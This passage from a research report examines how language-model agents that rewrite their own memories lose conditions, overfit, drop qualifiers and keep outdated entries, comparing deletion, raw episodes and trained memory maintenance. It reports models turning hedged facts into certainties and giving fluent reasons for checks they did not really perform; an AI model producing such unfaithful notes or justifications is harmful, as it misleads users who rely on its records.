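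The second mechanism is that a lesson loses the condition under which it applies. GPT-5-nano rewrote a memory for the household tasks in ALFWorld 200 times. An early version told the agent to use the desk lamp when a task involved examining an object under a light. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries began with some version of "Always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching", although only 8 of the 48 test tasks needed the lamp. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of the 48 tasks with the original memory, 22 with the final one and 19 with no memory.

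An audit could lose a condition in the same way, for example by shortening "Use management's figures only where no audited figure exists" to "Use management's figures". That would reverse the rule for Harrow Mills's 2024 revenue.

Factual notes lose qualifiers too. Liu and Zhao followed stored entries through four rounds of consolidation and counted those in which the timing of an event had changed. The share rose from 8.4% to 69.7% for Gemma and from 7.0% to 91.1% for Qwen. The share with changes in certainty or status, such as "might be breached" becoming "breached" or a plan being recorded as already carried out, rose from 15.8% to 78.1% for Gemma and from 12.0% to 92.6% for Qwen. Rewriting may not account for the whole increase, because the entries and settings also differed from round to round.

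The third mechanism is overfitting, in which a lesson fits the examples too closely. After repeated practice on one kind of puzzle, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on slight variations. Rewriting can also make a lesson too vague to use. GPT-5-mini's first lesson on recolouring the largest object mentioned "max size". After 50 rewrites, the lesson referred only to "a derived per-object numeric attribute".

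A single update can also damage the memory. In another ALFWorld run, an update merged 50 entries into one and cut the memory from 48,506 characters to 1,960. Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 37 tasks out of 48 to 24. Software could easily catch this failure by rejecting any update that removes most of the memory.

### Agents with full control of their memory

The test closest to self-filtering gave the model complete freedom. The researchers ran four models in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, with as much reasoning as each model allowed. The agents could inspect, revise and delete anything in their memory. The table gives the percentage of 50 puzzles solved:

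| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Every model's score rose at first, peaked after 32 to 128 steps, and then fell. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up with lower scores than they had without memory. GLM 5.2 returned to its starting score, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept a gain of eight points.

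Measuring a decline from the best of several scores exaggerates it, because the best score is partly luck. GPT-5.5 gained only one puzzle at its peak and later lost six. Luck is a less likely explanation for the declines of GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each lost 11 puzzles. It may also exaggerate the declines in a wider comparison, in which seven memory systems, including Mem0 and LangMem, each fell from their best score in at least one test.

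Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause. When the researchers padded prompts with other puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy fell by less than four points.

Better instructions recovered part of the accuracy GPT-5.4 lost with a damaged memory. An automatic method for improving prompts raised its accuracy from 47.9% to 66.3%. The resulting prompt told the model to treat stored lessons as tentative and to ignore any that conflicted with the puzzle's examples. This works when a puzzle comes with ten examples, but a report drafted from notes alone has no examples to check the lessons against.

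### Deleting entries and rewriting them

Zhang and colleagues also limited what GPT-5.4 could do to its memory as it worked through 400 puzzles with correct solutions, updating after each one. They then tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds, where it averaged 38.6% without memory:

| What the model could do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite lessons | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
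| Add and delete lessons | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the solved examples and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Allowing lessons to be deleted as well as added raised accuracy by 14 points compared with only adding them. That gain is only seven puzzles out of 50, and the three middle rows have no margins of error. But deletion also helped in the three other settings tested, by 4 to 10 points. The harm came from rewriting lessons and from letting old lessons influence new ones.

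This is encouraging for filters that only delete. Hiding the earlier lessons from the model worked even better here, but it is impractical because the model then cannot avoid repeating them. When it updated its memory after every eight puzzles, it accumulated nearly five times as many entries and eventually ran out of context.

Deletion is less useful when the stored material is already good. On ALFWorld, the researchers let a model choose which past episodes to keep. With GPT-5.4-mini, the task success rate was 81.9% using the chosen episodes, 91.1% using all of them, and 89.0% using a fixed subset of 64.

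Wrongly deleting an entry can also cause as many failures as distorting it. Liu and Zhao gave three models a correct memory entry, a distorted one or none, and asked questions that depended on it. Failure rates were 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted entry than with the correct one, and 93 to 99.5 points higher with no entry. An auditor would still prefer the missing entry if it led the model to write "not stated" instead of a false figure.

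### Raw episodes and rewritten memory

Three published systems that turn past work into lessons did worse on ALFWorld than simply keeping the episodes. These are average success rates over four runs, in per cent:

| Memory | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| All past episodes | 91.1 | 81.9 |
| ACE | 75.3 | 60.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 69.1 | 46.4 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 57.1 | 48.2 |

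The episodes in this comparison were summaries written by a model, rather than verbatim records, and they were never rewritten. The result therefore supports taking notes once and leaving them unchanged, as well as keeping the originals.

Lessons sometimes worked better than episodes. On AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks in simulated phone and web apps, two of the four models completed more tasks with a version of ACE than with any collection of episodes. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, completed 74% of tasks with ACE and at most 70% with episodes.

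In the puzzle experiments, agents that could keep raw examples generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to turn every example into a lesson. Turning off lessons worked at least as well as letting agents choose whether to write them. Agents that could read only the lessons did no better than agents with no memory. The benefit of choice was less clear in a later set of ten runs, where optional updates beat forced ones when the model updated after every puzzle (49.0% vs. 43.2%) but did worse when it updated after every 8 (39.8% vs. 47.8%) or every 32 (55.4% vs. 59.0%).

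*MoM* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared raw facts with the memory product Mem0 on questions about facts that changed. On questions that needed a single fact, accuracy was 71% to 86% with raw facts, depending on the length of the history, and 30% to 45% with Mem0. Labelling the raw facts with their order raised accuracy to 90% to 94%. On questions that linked several facts, accuracy was at most 17% with either method.

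Keeping old versions also lets a system undo mistakes. In another test from *MoM*, an update replaced a correct value with a wrong one, and a later message said the new value was wrong without repeating the old one. The system recovered the correct value every time if it had kept the earlier version, and never if it had deleted that version. This fits the compaction experiment by Colaco and Lahjouji, in which an archive preserved facts that repeated summaries lost.

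However, keeping every memory entry in active use can do harm. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated tasks in which the right action reversed partway through. After the reversal, the success rate was 21.0% with a memory that kept every entry in use, 30.9% with no memory, and 95.0% with a memory that moved contradicted entries out of use and into an archive. A fixed program, not a language model, chose the actions, and the software could tell exactly which entries concerned the same fact, which is rarely so easy with real notes.

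Limited space is the strongest argument for rewriting memory. In *Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read about 130,000 tokens of conversation a day and edited its memory each night. The memory could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth. At the end, the model answered 76% of questions correctly with nightly rewriting, compared with 14% when the memory held only the most recent messages that fit. Recall showed no downward trend for older facts.

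This is a useful counterexample to the declines in the puzzle experiments, but it covers only ten updates, and the agents in OpenCode were still improving at that point. The alternative was also weak because it threw away old messages instead of storing them for the software to search.

Zou also tested whether the model kept corrupted text out of its memory. When passages of *Moby-Dick* replaced or interrupted some of the messages, the model identified them as corrupted and stored none of the novel. When a plausible wrong detail replaced a right one, the model usually stored the wrong detail as fact. Accuracy on questions whose correct answer still appeared in another message was 40%, compared with 75% for uncorrupted conversations.

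One possible compromise is to treat facts and narrative differently. The instructions in *Use and Disuse* (2026) tell a model to retell past events in less detail at each consolidation, but to keep every identifying detail and relation in established knowledge. This should preserve conditions such as "only where no audited figure exists", but it would preserve a mistaken fact just as well until a later statement corrected it.

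### Outdated entries in a grid game

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested filtering in a game where a wrong memory does immediate harm. An agent crosses a frozen lake of 8 by 8 squares, some of which are holes. Its memory holds one entry per square, such as "SAFE at (2,5)". Some squares then change, so a square listed as safe may now be a hole. The agent always receives a correct text description of the whole current grid.

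The researchers compared four arrangements. The agent had no memory, the raw memory, a memory it had checked in one go before starting, or a memory it had checked in batches of ten entries. In both kinds of check, the model compared the entries with the current grid and the software removed those it judged outdated. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in death when 12 to 16 changes had been requested in clusters, which made about 14% of entries outdated:

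| Model | No memory | Raw memory | Checked in one go | Checked in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 74.4 | 66.0 | 31.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0 | 49.6 | 34.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6 | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

For GPT-4o, checking in batches prevented about 92% of the extra deaths that the raw memory caused, while the single check prevented about 18%. The other three models got most of the benefit from a single check. None of the four models died less often with a filtered memory than with no memory.

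An agent could also fail by running out of moves, so avoiding death did not guarantee success. GPT-4o reached the goal in 32.8% of games with the batch-checked memory and 28.8% with none. When the changes were scattered or happened during the game, GPT-4o died less often and succeeded more often with filtered memory than with no memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without memory under all three patterns of change.

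Perfect labels did not detectably improve GPT-4o's performance any further, so the accuracy of the check was no longer the limiting factor. The agent sometimes stepped into a hole even after the software had removed the memory entry that listed that square as safe.

The checks worked much less reliably when the grid was an image. GLM-5.1 flagged "safe" entries as outdated 5.0% of the time when the square was still safe and 4.5% of the time when it had become a hole. The picture had almost no effect on the model's verdicts, though it gave fluent reasons for them. Scanned pages in an audit file might cause the same problem.

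We can infer little from the game about how often a filter would fail in report writing. Each memory entry concerns one square, the evidence for it is in plain view, and "safe" and "hole" are unambiguous. An auditor's model must find the relevant document and then decide whether "might be breached" supports "breached". The game agent could also play without memory, because the current grid contains everything it needs, whereas a model working through a 20,000-page file has to keep notes.

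Two findings are more likely to apply to professional reports. A model can act on an old note even when the correct information is in the same prompt, so reopening a document does not guarantee that the model will follow it. A model may also be much better at checking a few memory entries at a time than the whole memory at once, which would be easy to test on a finished audit file.

### Training a model to maintain its memory

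All these models used general abilities to manage a memory, and training might make them better at it. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence in *TRUSTMEM*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read text in chunks and add, revise or delete memory entries after each chunk.

During training, the model produced several alternative sets of edits for each chunk. A second model, which the training did not change, scored them on three points:

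- **Coverage:** whether the memory kept the important information in the new text.
- **Preservation:** whether valid older entries survived intact.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the new text or the earlier memory supported everything the model had added or changed.

Training then made the highest-scoring edits more likely and the lowest-scoring ones less likely. It also rewarded compact entries, valid commands and correct answers drawn from the finished memory. The faithfulness check has a weakness in long runs, because it can count an error already in the memory as support for a new one.

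The trained model averaged 65.7 on MemoryAgentBench, a set of tasks it had not trained on, against 59.2 for the best alternative tested. On examples held out from its training collection, it scored 66.3 against 61.9. The second score fell to 58.7 without the reward based on the second model's scores, so checking each update seems to have helped considerably.

On HaluMem, the trained model's F1 score for extracting facts was 69.5, about 12 points above the best alternative in the comparison. The comparison did not include MemOS, which had extracted 74.1% of the facts in the original HaluMem study. The trained model extracted 56.7%. MemOS also handled more updates and questions correctly.

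The trained model's rate of hallucinated answers on HaluMem was only 6.1%, but its correct answers, hallucinations and omissions add up to 74%, compared with about 100% for every other system in the table. If some of the missing 26% or so were hallucinations, the model's advantage could shrink or disappear.

Yang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini check individual updates for errors. It found omissions in 8.08% of them, corrupted facts in 0.14% and hallucinations in 0.01%. These rates were 40%, 79% and 50% lower than the best alternative for each type of error. The drop in hallucinations means very little in practice, since it is from about two updates in 10,000 to one.

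The judge may also have been lenient. In the maths experiment by Rajput and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini missed more than half of a stronger model's wrong answers. On HaluMem, only 67.8% of the trained model's entries counted as accurate. Even in an example that the paper presents as a success, the stored entry omits a condition. The source text states that only the Chinese emperor could wear yellow before the republic, but the entry reads "Chinese emperor—yellow".

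The omission rate is probably the most informative of the three, and it suggests that training can reduce the most common fault. It is less clear whether training prevents decline, because the researchers measured errors per update but did not track how they built up. Running the trained model through 400 updates of the puzzle memory, alongside a copy that kept only raw examples, would test this.
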